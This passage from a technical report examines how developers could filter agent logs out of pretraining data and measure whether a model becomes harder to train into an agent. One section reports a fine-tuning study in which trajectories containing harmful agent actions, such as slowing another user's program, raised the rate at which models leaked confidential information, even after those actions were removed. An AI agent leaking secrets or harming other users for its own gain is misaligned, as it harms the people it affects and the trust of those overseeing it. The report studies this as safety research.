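4. A deduplication step removes near-copies.

To remove agentic data, a developer could keep the loose screen and train the classifier on new labels, but would need to change the quality rules and deduplication. Agent logs are full of symbols and raw code, so the quality rules would drop many of them from the set marked for removal and leave them in the corpus. Deduplication should find and remove every copy of a detected agent log, instead of keeping one copy of each document.

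FastText is quick because it uses a simple method. It averages learned vectors for a document's words and short phrases into one vector v, then computes the probability p = σ(w·v + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging discards nearly all information about order. An agent's repair of the basket function and a forum thread about the same bug could use much the same words but differ in the sequence of action, result and next action. A classifier that reads the text in order can detect that sequence, but it needs far more computing power.

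Larger classifiers are not always better in practice. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about weapons, using documents that language models had written for the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the team added Claude as a second check on the small model's choices in real pretraining data, the filter stopped working, and the weapons knowledge of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer should therefore test a filter for agent logs on pages from the actual corpus.

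One of the six methods might suit agent logs in unfamiliar formats. The developer trains a "canary" model on the unwanted material and flags a document x if L_base(x) − L_canary(x) is large, where L_base and L_canary are the average loss per token of an ordinary model and the canary. A canary trained on trajectories would predict the next step of an agent log better than an ordinary model would, perhaps even if the labels and tool names were new. It might also predict technical manuals better, so the filter could flag those too. The developer would have to run every document through two language models.

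The choice of training examples matters as much as the method. If every positive example comes from a few published datasets, the classifier may learn their templates and miss the same behaviour elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* had a similar problem because its examples of dangerous biology were scientific papers, so it used a language model to rewrite each one as a lecture, an exam and an article. A developer could similarly render each agent trajectory in a dozen formats, including plain prose.

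Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. If the model was large enough, flagging more text compensated for a poor classifier but weakened the model's other abilities. They also found that a classifier for single tokens still worked well when it was trained on labels for whole documents. A developer who wants to remove single tool calls might therefore need only a set of trajectories and a set of ordinary pages as training examples.

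### Paying for accuracy

An accurate classifier can require a lot of labeling and computation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a search for web pages rich in facts, and a search for agentic data would need similar resources. Yandex had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The two classifiers had close overall scores, but pages that the larger one rated highly gave the most consistent benchmark gains, and the smaller one had been rejecting some of those pages.

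Running the 8-billion-weight classifier over the entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, possibly about as much as the main stage of pretraining. The model being pretrained uses roughly 3 billion weights per token and trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in that stage. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take one GPU about 220,000 hours at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

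Yandex used a cascade instead. Lightweight filters with loose thresholds ran first, and the large classifier processed only about 5% of the corpus. The cascade cut compute more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents.

Recall of 95% is excellent for collecting agent logs, but a removal filter with the same recall would leave one log in twenty in the training data. In a cascade that removes only what every stage flags, total recall is the product of the recalls at each stage, so three stages at 98% each find about 94% of the logs. Improving the last classifier would not help with logs that earlier stages missed.

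The early stages should therefore catch nearly all agentic data, even if they also flag many other documents. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* found 98% of the dangerous documents in a test set, though only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous. It contained 6,178 technical terms, chosen because they were fairly specific to the unwanted papers. Agent logs contain fewer such terms. Words like "test", "file" and "failed" are common in ordinary writing about software, so a blocklist with the same recall would probably send many more documents to the stage that uses more compute.

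### Small error rates in a large corpus

Even a very good classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has 10 billion documents and that 1 in 10,000 is an agent transcript. Suppose also that the classifier finds 99% of the transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Agent transcripts | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000,000 | 9,999,000,000 |
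| Removed | 990,000 | about 100 million |
| Left in | 10,000 | about 9.9 billion |

The filter discards about a hundred harmless documents for every transcript it removes. If a share π of the corpus is agentic, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless documents wrongly flagged, then precision is rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). Here f is 1 in 100 and precision is about 1%. To raise precision to one half, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

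A second check on the flagged documents would reduce the harmless losses. If it has the same error rates as the first filter and its mistakes are independent, those losses fall from 100 million documents to 1 million, while the missed transcripts rise from 10,000 to 19,900. In practice the reduction would be smaller because the mistakes would overlap. If one classifier misclassifies a shell session, another trained on the same labels probably will too.

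The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* averaged about 1,200 tokens per document. At that length, the imagined corpus would hold 12 trillion tokens, and the filter would remove about 120 billion harmless ones. A random loss of 1% would be easy to accept, but these losses would fall mostly on writing about software.

If the 10,000 missed transcripts were as long as the average coding trajectory in *TrajLong* (83,000 tokens), they would total 830 million tokens, nearly three times what the *Deep Ignorance* team used to attack its filtered models. That text would probably teach the model much less when scattered through 12 trillion other tokens than in concentrated fine-tuning. But Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large models might learn an unwanted ability from the few examples a filter misses.

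### A cut-off date

A developer could avoid most of this work by using only text from before agent logs became common. SWE-agent, one of the harnesses in NVIDIA's collection, dates from 2024, and *TOUCAN* from 2025. Even without a classifier, a corpus that ended in 2022 would contain very few agent logs of any format.

The crawl date is the safest date to use. A page in a 2019 crawl must have existed by then, whereas the date printed on a page can be wrong, and the page's owner may have added material later. Using crawl dates loses old pages that only a recent crawl picked up. Code repositories need similar care, since today's copy of an old project may include files that an agent wrote last month.

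A date cut-off doesn't remove older records of people acting on computers, such as the terminal sessions and debugging stories that programmers posted long before 2022. It also doesn't cover text that the developer generates for training, which has no crawl date and may come from a model trained as an agent.

A model trained only on older text would lack information about later events, programming libraries and security flaws. A developer could reduce this gap by including older text unfiltered and adding newer text only if it comes from sources that rarely contain logs, such as newspapers and encyclopedias, or passes a strict classifier. The errors in the 10-billion-document example would then affect only the newer part of the corpus.

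### Borderline documents

All these methods need a definition of agentic data, and many ordinary documents nearly fit it. A designer would have to decide how to treat at least five classes of these borderline documents.

| Class | Resemblance to an agent log | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks with outputs | Each piece of code is followed by its result, and often by another attempt | A person usually wrote them, often to teach |
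| Shell sessions | Commands alternate with the computer's responses | Help pages and tutorials rely on them |
| Build logs | They record commands, errors and test results | They usually follow a fixed script and contain no decisions |
| Pull-request discussions | Someone proposes a change to a program, reviewers object, and the author revises it | They explain why code changed |
| API documentation | It gives schemas, sample calls and sample responses | Programmers need it for ordinary work |

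Existing pipelines already include some of these choices for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues convert notebooks to plain Python files, which normally drops the outputs, and they exclude log files by file type. A filter could easily copy both rules. However, Jiang and colleagues treat API documentation as prime material for teaching tool use, and they list a corpus built partly from pull requests as containing agent trajectories.

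Which records to remove depends on what the filter is meant to achieve. A designer could remove only records in which a language model was acting. That would keep notebooks and shell sessions written by people, but it is seldom clear from a web page who typed the commands, and a model can presumably learn from a skilled person's session as well as from an agent's. It would be easier to remove every record in which actions alternate with results, and this would remove human sessions too.

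The most ambitious rule would remove whatever makes a model a better agent. Rathi and Radford suggest that future filters might estimate each document's influence on an ability instead of judging its topic. Applied to agentic ability, such a filter could remove much more than agent logs. Jiang and colleagues argue that the knowledge behind tool use is spread across manuals, code repositories and API specifications, most of which don't look like demonstrations. If a filter removed all of these, few developers would want the resulting model.

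The most workable rule to try first seems to be to remove alternating actions and results, whoever produced them, and keep the documentation. The developer should label the borderline classes separately, so that it can train small models with and without each class and measure which ones matter.

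## How much agentic material stays in ordinary web text and code?

Even a good filter leaves some agentic material behind. The amount depends on how broadly "agentic" is defined, and broader definitions include documents that look less like agent trajectories. Logs of language models doing tasks make up a tiny share of public text. Records of people's own software work, such as bug reports and the changes that fixed them, total hundreds of billions of tokens. Instructions for doing things with a computer or another machine may appear in a seventh of ordinary web text.

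### Logs of agents at work

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, runs coding agents on its own servers. For public repositories, anyone can view each task and its log. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions (single runs of an agent) from May 2025 to September 2026. The logs include failed runs and contain 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments and results. Only 2.18% of the 1.86 million repositories searched had any agent tasks.

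Some programmers also publish logs from agents they run on their own computers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories, saved with SpecStory, a tool that exports an agent's chat history as a text file. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 repositories whose owners use another logging tool, Entire.

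These collections are small compared with a pretraining corpus. If every session were as long as the average coding trajectory in *TrajLong*, about 83,000 tokens, the *AgentLogs* sessions would total 53 billion tokens and the other two collections under 3 billion. All three together would equal less than 0.4% of FineWeb, which has about 15 trillion tokens.

An ordinary crawl would pick up only a fraction of that. Richards and colleagues had to fetch their logs through an undocumented GitHub interface and released them as data tables, which a web crawler would normally skip. Entire keeps its logs on a separate branch of each repository, so a developer who copies only the main branch would miss them. The SpecStory files are the most likely to get into a code corpus by accident because they are ordinary text files, but they are easy to exclude since they all sit in `.specstory/history`.

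Agent logs are also accumulating on Hugging Face. Since April 2026, people have been able to upload raw session files from three coding agents, and the site recognizes the formats and tags the datasets as traces, according to Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026). A developer can use the tag to exclude all of these datasets from pretraining.

The counts are consistent with Singhal and colleagues' remark that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. But their example is an NVIDIA corpus from 2025, and most of the public logs are newer, so a corpus collected in 2027 will probably contain more of them.

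How much more is hard to predict, because public logs do not always grow with the use of agents. Sessions on GitHub's agent platform peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and had fallen to about 840 a day by September. Most logs never become public. Richards and colleagues mention a Microsoft study that covered 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only aggregate figures.

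### Pull requests that agents write

Agents leave far more finished work than logs on the web. In September 2026, about 110 million GitHub pull requests began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March.

Counts that rely on visible marks are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks public repositories, found an agent's mark on 21% of the pull requests it sampled through October. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) uses a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests, identified by agents' accounts, labels from agent platforms and the metadata of the code changes.

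GitHub and Amplifying may be counting different sets of repositories, which could explain part of the gap between 40% and 21%. Another likely reason is that many programmers submit an agent's draft under their own names. A filter that relied on marks of agent authorship would miss those drafts.

Missing them may not matter much. Richards and colleagues point out that a pull request shows the result of an agent's work but not which files the agent read, which commands it ran or how it responded when a test failed. In the shopping basket example, the pull request would contain one changed line and perhaps a sentence about the skipped price, but not the failed test that led the agent to the fault. A model can learn from this what a good repair looks like, but little about how to find or check one.

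### Issues, code changes and build logs

Records of people's software work more closely resemble agent trajectories. In a GitHub issue, someone reports a problem to be solved, and the linked pull request records how programmers tried to solve it. Singhal and colleagues collected such records for NVIDIA's midtraining and counted the tokens in each source.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Contents of a typical document |
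|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 216.9 | Code from a repository, the problem report, review comments and the final change |
| Whole repositories | 104.1 | An introductory file, then the code, with related files next to each other |
| Code changes | 16.0 | Files before and after a change, or the history of one file |
| Build and system logs | 6.5 | Messages from computers and automatic tests |
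| Agent trajectories, for comparison | 39.4 | Full records of agent runs |

The four natural sources total 343.5 billion tokens, almost nine times as many as the trajectories. This total leaves out some such data, because NVIDIA used only sources with permissive licences and took pull requests only from repositories with at least ten stars. But much of the pull-request figure, the largest of the four, is ordinary code. The 12.1 million pull requests yield between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens, depending on how much of the surrounding repository each document includes.

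NVIDIA assembled these documents for midtraining, so the table does not directly show what an ordinary pretraining corpus contains. The repositories, however, came from NVIDIA's pretraining corpus, so the base model could already have been trained on the same files, though in shorter pieces. Issue and pull-request pages are also public, and a web crawl can collect some of them.

The logs resemble agent work less than their name suggests, since little of the text records anyone's decisions. At least 30% of the logs come from supercomputers, and others come from data-processing systems and Windows machines. Singhal and colleagues added them because agents constantly have to read such output and pull requests don't include it. They cut the raw logs into segments with 120 lines of context and 16 lines for the model to predict.

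The table has no separate row for notebooks and shell sessions, although they alternate actions and results more clearly than most of the sources it lists. Tool definitions also appear in the source code of agent software. Jiang and colleagues searched GitHub specifically for repositories about agents and the Model Context Protocol because these repositories show how programs define tools and coordinate their use.

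Some of these natural records teach skills that an agent needs. Singhal and colleagues trained two copies of a model on 10 billion tokens each, one with no code-change data and one with code changes making up half its tokens. They gave each model the complete history of a file and asked for the final version. The model trained without code changes reproduced 1.3% of the files exactly, and the model trained with them reproduced 29.8%. An agent that edits a file many times needs to keep track of its contents in much the same way.

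The effect on complete agent tasks was much smaller. After full fine-tuning, a model midtrained on the natural sources alone scored less than one point higher on SWE-bench Verified than a model with no midtraining. This suggests that more natural data adds little after ordinary pretraining, but it doesn't show how much worse a model would do if pretraining had included none.

### Procedures described in prose

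A help page on resetting a password contains a goal, a series of actions and often a warning about what might go wrong. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to turn such text into training data for agents. They sampled about 250,000 segments from Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. A classifier labeled about 14% of them, or roughly 35,000, as containing multi-step workflows.

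The classifier's instructions limited this category to operations with an app, a website, a computer or another machine, such as a robot or an elevator, so a soup recipe would not normally count. If the same share held for FineWeb, and these segments were of average length, the corpus would contain about 2 trillion tokens of such text. The true share could be higher or lower, since Ultra-FineWeb has already been quality-filtered and the classifier presumably makes mistakes.

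Xu and colleagues built a pipeline called GEM to convert the text into trajectories:

1. A language model discards segments that do not describe a multi-step operation.
2. A model lists the steps of each workflow and any rules, such as one step having to come before another. It then invents a tool for each step and writes a JSON schema for it.
3. GLM-4.6, a predecessor of GLM-5, writes a complete conversation in one pass. It supplies the user's requests, the assistant's tool calls and the tools' responses. No real tool runs.
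4. A refinement stage rewrites the conversation to make it harder, with more tools, vaguer requests and traps such as a request that breaks a rule.
5. Software checks the format, and another model rejects conversations in which the assistant made up the value of an argument.

In the paper's notation, the input is a text segment c. The output is a set of tools P = {p_1, …, p_m} and a trajectory T = {s, (u_1, a_1, o_1), …, (u_n, a_n, o_n)}. Here s is the opening instructions, u_t is the user's request at turn t, a_t is the assistant's reply or tool call, and o_t is the tool's response.

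The team fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 10,000 of these trajectories and tested them on the 800 multi-turn tasks in BFCL, some of which leave out a tool or a piece of information that the model needs. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 28.35% to 44.88%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 18.00% to 30.25%. Qwen3-32B also improved from 43.20% to 55.48% on the retail part of tau2-bench, although none of the new trajectories came from that benchmark's simulated shop.

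### How much of the gain comes from the text?

A worked example in the paper shows how much GLM-4.6 and the refinement stage add. The source text describes picture frames, with advice on measuring and limits on size. In the finished trajectory, a customer named Sarah wants to frame a large photograph for an exhibition. The assistant asks for her email address, looks up her account and calculates the frame's dimensions. A tool then returns an error because the frame is too big for non-glare glass, and the assistant has to change the plan. The language models took the subject and the size limits from the text and added the customer, the account, the tools and every decision by the assistant, including the recovery from the error.

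Xu and colleagues also trained models on trajectories that had skipped the refinement stage:

| BFCL multi-turn score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.00% | 28.35% |
| After unrefined trajectories | 26.00% | 32.50% |
| After refined trajectories | 30.25% | 44.88% |

The unrefined trajectories account for about 4 of the 16.5 points Qwen3-32B gained (a quarter) and 8 of the 12.25 points Qwen3-8B gained (about two-thirds). On the retail tasks, they lowered the larger model's score from 43.20% to 40.35%. It seems the larger model could already do most of what the simpler conversations covered.

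The teacher, GLM-4.6, also wrote the unrefined trajectories, so even the figure of a quarter from this comparison does not separate the text's contribution from the teacher's. To measure the text's contribution alone, the team would have needed to generate 10,000 trajectories with the same teacher without showing it any text, perhaps from a list of topics, and compare the results.

The strongest evidence that the text matters is a comparison with *TOUCAN*, whose trajectories also came from language models but used tools from real services. Fine-tuning on 50,000 *TOUCAN* examples raised Qwen3-32B only to 35.00%. GEM may have done better because the text gave it a wider range of situations, or because it used a different teacher and had much longer conversations, averaging 46 messages against about 6 turns in *TOUCAN*.

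Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on GEM's 10,000 examples to do the entire conversion from text to trajectories. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on this converter's trajectories, scored 28.38%, nearly as high as with the original trajectories. The score was 28.50% when the converter used text from the how-to site WikiHow instead of general web text, so the source made little difference. A small model could produce the final trajectories, though it had been trained on a large model's examples.

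Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test of text without a teacher's trajectories. They midtrained a 4-billion-parameter model on different parts of their tool-use corpus, then fine-tuned every version in the same way.

| Midtraining data | BFCL multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.50% |
| Filtered documents and code | 13.90% |
| The same, plus trajectories that a model wrote from the documents | 21.00% |
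| The complete corpus, with further trajectories based on real tools | 26.63% |

The plain documents did help with single calls, raising the score from 43.75% to 52.60% on the part of BFCL that draws on real users' requests. The model apparently learned from manuals and code how tools work, but not how to carry on a conversation that requires several of them. It learned that from the trajectories, which a stronger model had written.

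As with NVIDIA's natural data, these experiments show that more prose adds little to multi-turn tool use, but they don't show how a model would perform if its pretraining contained no written procedures.

A developer who removed a seventh of the web would lose a lot of training data for an uncertain benefit. Outsiders could still download the same pages and convert them with an open model. The stronger reason to keep this prose in the corpus is that models seem to learn little about multi-turn tool use from it unless a model first turns it into trajectories.

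### Rebuilding the work behind finished code

Finished programs also contain traces of the work that went into them. If file A uses functions from file B, the programmer probably wrote B first, or at least planned it. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this process from about 300,000 GitHub repositories and train a model on it.

The researchers had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters simulate a team of agents. A main agent looks at the finished repository, writes a request that might have led to it, and plans the order of the files. For each file, a sub-agent then plans the code, reads the other files it needs, and writes the file. To keep the simulation accurate, the researchers replaced the model's version of each file with the real one whenever an agent read or wrote it, so only the plans and the reasoning were invented.

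The team then improved the reasoning with a search. Good reasoning should make the real code easy to predict, so the search aimed to maximize log p(x | z), where z is the reasoning and x is the real code. In each of three rounds, the model proposed two alternatives for each step, and the software kept one if it made the real code more predictable.

The main experiment compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B after 20 billion more tokens of training. For each version, 12% of those tokens came from the 300,000 repositories, either as plain code or as reconstructed trajectories, and the other 88% were the same. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions, and APTBench turns pieces of agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer.

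| Form of the repository data | HumanEval | APTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 34.76% | 29.02% |
| Reconstructed trajectories | 36.59% | 30.10% |
| Reconstructed trajectories with improved reasoning | 37.20% | 29.65% |

The trajectories beat plain code by only a point or two. Most of the improvement on HumanEval came from the code itself, since a model trained without these repositories scored 16.46%. Finished code may already contain most of what the reconstruction makes explicit, or the reconstruction may have left out the most useful parts. The simulated agents only read and write files, and because the real code always replaces theirs, they never run a failing test or have to repair a mistake.

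The second explanation fits Singhal and colleagues' stated reasons for using real trajectories, which are to teach testing and recovery from failure. Either way, the small gap on APTBench is weak evidence about agents, because the models only answered questions about agent work and the researchers did not fine-tune them as agents afterwards.

### Traits that survive filtering

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* gives developers a reason not to delete the worst steps from an agent log and keep the rest. May Dixit had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent sometimes did something harmful, such as slowing down another user's program to speed up its own work. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a second, filtered set. For a third set, it wrote harmless trajectories from scratch.

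Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and placed the resulting models in simulated workplace situations where they could leak confidential information.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Trajectories that were harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. The remaining steps still passed on the tendency, perhaps through the choice of tools or the order of the calls. Dixit calls this phantom transfer and does not claim to know the mechanism. The leak rate also depended on the generating model, and was 11.0% instead of 15.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmless trajectories.

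The finding is narrow because it comes from one model, one kind of fine-tuning and one wording of the main test, and the trajectories contained no written reasoning. Blackmail, the other behaviour in the same set of scenarios, stayed below 3% for every version of the model, and tests for scheming found none. Fine-tuning on even harmless trajectories more than tripled the leak rate, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning on tool use in general.

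The result supports removing an entire agent log when any part of it is unwanted. It also suggests that text from agents could influence a model's behaviour even after a filter has removed the obvious signs. If that holds for pretraining, models trained on the millions of agent-written pull requests on GitHub might pick up some of the agents' tendencies, although the experiment did not test this.

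Dixit's results do not show that agent skills can pass through filtered text in the same way. Dixit measured a propensity, which may be easier to pass on than a new ability. The filtered trajectories also kept their ordinary tool calls, so a model could have learned tool use from them directly. Scores did not decline on MMLU, the only capability test, but it consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects and does not involve tools.

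A researcher could test whether text still teaches agentic skills after filtering by removing every tool call and result from a set of trajectories, leaving only the agents' explanations and summaries. The researcher would train one model on this text and another on similar text written by people. If the first model later learned tool use faster, a developer would have to treat everything that agents write as agentic data, including the 110 million pull requests a month.

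## How can we measure whether a model is harder to train into an agent?

Researchers could test a filter by training a filtered model and an ordinary one as agents. They could compare the models' scores after the same amount of training, or compare how much training each needs to reach the same score. The same filter can look much more effective on one measure than on the other. Both measures require a lot of retraining, so developers have looked for tests that take less compute and work on the base model.

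### The score gap and the budget ratio

If S_with(T) and S_without(T) are again the scores of the models with and without agentic data after T tokens of retraining, the score gap at that budget is

G(T) = S_with(T) − S_without(T).

Now fix a target score s, and let T_with(s) and T_without(s) be the number of tokens each model needs to reach it. The budget ratio is

R(s) = T_without(s) / T_with(s).

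The ratio directly compares how much retraining the models need. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used a similar idea in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They expressed the value of pretraining as the amount of data a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss, and found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data.

The relation between the score gap G and the data ratio R depends on how fast scores are rising. If both models gain b points each time the budget doubles, then G = b log₂ R. At ten points per doubling, a five-point gap means a ratio of about 1.4, so the outsider needs about 40% more data. At one point per doubling, the same gap means a ratio of 32. Scores often climb quickly at first and then level off, so a large gap early in training may take little extra data to close, while a small gap late in training may take a lot. If the filtered model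 levels off below the target score, the researcher can only report a lower bound on the ratio.

*Kimi-Dev* (2025) compares how much agent training different versions of a model need to reach the same score. The team first trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen base model to repair software in a fixed sequence of steps, using midtraining, then fine-tuning, then RL. It then trained the original model and the version from each stage as agents, using eight amounts of training from zero to about 400 million tokens. The original model needed the full 400 million to reach its best score. The version that had been through all three stages matched that score after about 8 million, a ratio of 48. Removing agent logs from pretraining would probably produce a much smaller ratio, because the stronger version had also had about 150 billion tokens of midtraining on software work.

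Comparing these models at a single budget would have been misleading. With almost no agent data, the version with only midtraining did worse than the two later versions, but it had caught up with the final one by 200 trajectories. The fine-tuned version's score dropped sharply at that same budget. Singhal and colleagues also saw gaps change with the budget. As fine-tuning increased from 33 to 100 billion tokens, their midtrained model's advantage grew from 0.8 to 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but shrank from 8.2 to 3.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

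The size of the gap also depends on the harness. The 3.8-point gap was measured in the OpenHands harness. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, the gap between the same two models was 19.0 points, and the average over six harnesses was 11.6. Both models did best in OpenHands, so an outsider who could choose the harness would face only the 3.8-point gap. A developer who tested a filter only in Codex would overestimate how much protection it gives.

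Researchers also need to repeat their tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses and at two sampling settings, ten times for each combination. With nothing changed between runs, scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Always choosing the most likely token did not remove the variation and lowered one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a fair comparison also needs suitable sampling settings.

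If single benchmark runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of m runs has a standard error of σ√(2/m). With σ at 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.1 points for one run of each model and 0.7 for ten. If scores rise by one point per doubling, a two-point error in the gap changes the estimated ratio by a factor of four. Repeating the benchmark does not measure variation in the training itself. Singhal and colleagues trained each version once, and they warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

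### Running the base model as an agent

Putting the base model in a harness and counting the tasks it solves would take less compute than retraining it first. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, tried this with six base models on SWE-bench Verified. Five of them solved nothing, although their fully trained versions solved between 38.8% and 80.6% of the tasks. More attempts seldom help, and Yu and colleagues write that pass@k is typically zero even for very large k. The sixth model, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, but its fully trained version came only fourth of the six. The team suspects that the base model was simply more familiar with the format of agent work.

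Most of these failures probably have little to do with programming, because a harness requires a valid tool call and a base model continues the document instead. When the team ended the prompt with a label announcing a tool call, one model wrote ordinary prose 48% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it also invented a tool's response or a message from the user. Most unfiltered models would probably score zero on such a test, as would a filtered one.

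Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* by changing the format. Their harness presents the work as a plain text log, with headings above the reasoning and simple tags around commands and their output. It begins each task with three steps from another model's run, and gives a hint the first time the model repeats an action or tries to submit without editing anything.

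Six base models then solved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model and the harness. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33.0% in this format but only 4.3% when the whole exchange had to be in JSON. An outsider could switch formats in the same way without training the model, so a developer who tested a filtered model only with JSON tool calls would conclude that it was safer than it is.

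The team also tested its own 30-billion-parameter model at several points in its training. Before the model had trained on any trajectories, 97% of its tool calls were valid but it solved only 10.2% of the tasks, which shows that a model can master the format and still be a poor agent. The next stage added trajectory-like data and lengthened the passages from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Afterwards the model solved 27.3% of the tasks and tested its changes more often. Because the data and the passage length changed at the same time, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the trajectories.

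Scores on this kind of test don't measure how hard a model is to retrain. Two Qwen base models were 14.5 points apart before fine-tuning, but only 5.0 points apart after the team fine-tuned both on the same 70,000 examples.

### Three tests at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues avoid much of the format problem by letting a stronger agent do the early work. They collected successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, then replayed each run to find the point at which the agent had solved the task. They call this the decisive step:

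t* = min{t ∈ C : V(P_t) = 1}

Here C is the set of steps that changed the code, and P_t is the combined change up to and including step t. V is 1 if the code then passes the task's tests and 0 if it fails. In the shopping basket example, the decisive step is the third, where the agent replaced `prices[1:]` with `prices`. The team gives the base model everything before the decisive step as context and tests it in three ways.

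Decisive-Action BPB measures how much probability the model gives to the action that the successful agent took:

BPB = −(1/|B|) Σ_j log₂ p(x_j | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens x_j of the action, and |B| is the action's length in bytes. A lower value means the model gives the action a higher probability. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split text into tokens differently. The team leaves the tool call's brackets, quotation marks and field names out of the calculation, so unfamiliarity with the format has little effect on a model's score. That would help researchers who study filtering tell whether a model lacks a skill or only doesn't know the format.

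In the patch multiple-choice test, the model chooses among four possible actions. One is the successful action, and the others are attempts by various models that failed the task's tests. The base model may reason for up to 1,000 tokens before choosing a letter. The team repeats each question with the options in four different positions to cancel any preference for a particular letter. Guessing would score 25%, and the ten base models scored between 29% and 51% on questions from DeepSWE.

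In prefix-conditioned pass@K, the model takes over from the original agent at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the task with its own solution. The harness supplies the opening characters of each tool call, because base models otherwise often fail to start one. A task counts as solved if any of K attempts passes the tests, even if the solution is very different from the original agent's. With 32 attempts, the base models solved between 2.5% and 45.8% of the DeepSWE tasks from the decisive step.

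### How well the tests predict final scores

Yu and colleagues compared how each test ranked the ten base models with how the models ranked on SWE-bench Verified after full training. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ten models without ties, ρ = 1 − Σd²/165, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

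| Test of the base model | ρ, using DeepSWE runs | ρ, using SWE-bench Verified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Patch multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@16 | 0.952 | 0.988 |

The test ranked all ten models correctly except for one pair of neighbours, whose final scores were only 0.6 points apart, giving a rank correlation of 0.988. The choice of step also affected the correlation, which fell from 0.964 to 0.915 when the team calculated BPB over every step of the DeepSWE runs.

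Ordinary code tests were worse at predicting the final agent scores. The best was RepoBench, where a model completes a line of code using information from other files, with a correlation of 0.830. A test of predicting a program's output reached 0.758. MBPP, a test of writing short Python functions, had almost no correlation (0.091), and HumanEval had a negative one (−0.394). One reason is that the models' scores on these tests were too close together, ranging from 67% to 86% on MBPP, while the final agent scores ranged from 39% to 81%. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, where scores on common knowledge tests were only weakly related to later performance on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. A developer could therefore learn very little from a filtered model's HumanEval score about how hard the model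 is to turn into an agent.

These correlations are high, but they come from only ten models, which differ so much in size and quality that any test of general quality would rank them fairly well. The developers also trained their models in different ways. To check whether this mattered, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens. The final order matched the public scores. All three tests predicted this order when based on runs from SWE-bench Pro, but two of them reversed a pair of models when based on runs from DeepSWE.

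An older benchmark, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), gives another reason for caution. It tests whether base models can pick the next command or plan in an agent run. Wrong options include shuffled installation steps and plans taken from later in the same run. Qin, Xi and colleagues built it because general tests predicted agent scores poorly. Six models with nearly equal MMLU scores differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after full training.

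Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of APTBench's software questions and judged 43.2% invalid because the official answer was wrong or not the only right one. In one question, two options had the same text but only one counted as correct. Yet the average score on the software questions had a rank correlation of 0.879 with final SWE-bench Verified scores. The average score on APTBench's web-research questions had a slightly higher correlation, 0.903, even though SWE-bench Verified tests code repair. It seems that a test can rank ten very different models well without measuring coding-agent skill in particular.

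All these comparisons also use final scores, so they don't show whether BPB or the other tests can predict a budget ratio.

### What a lower BPB is worth

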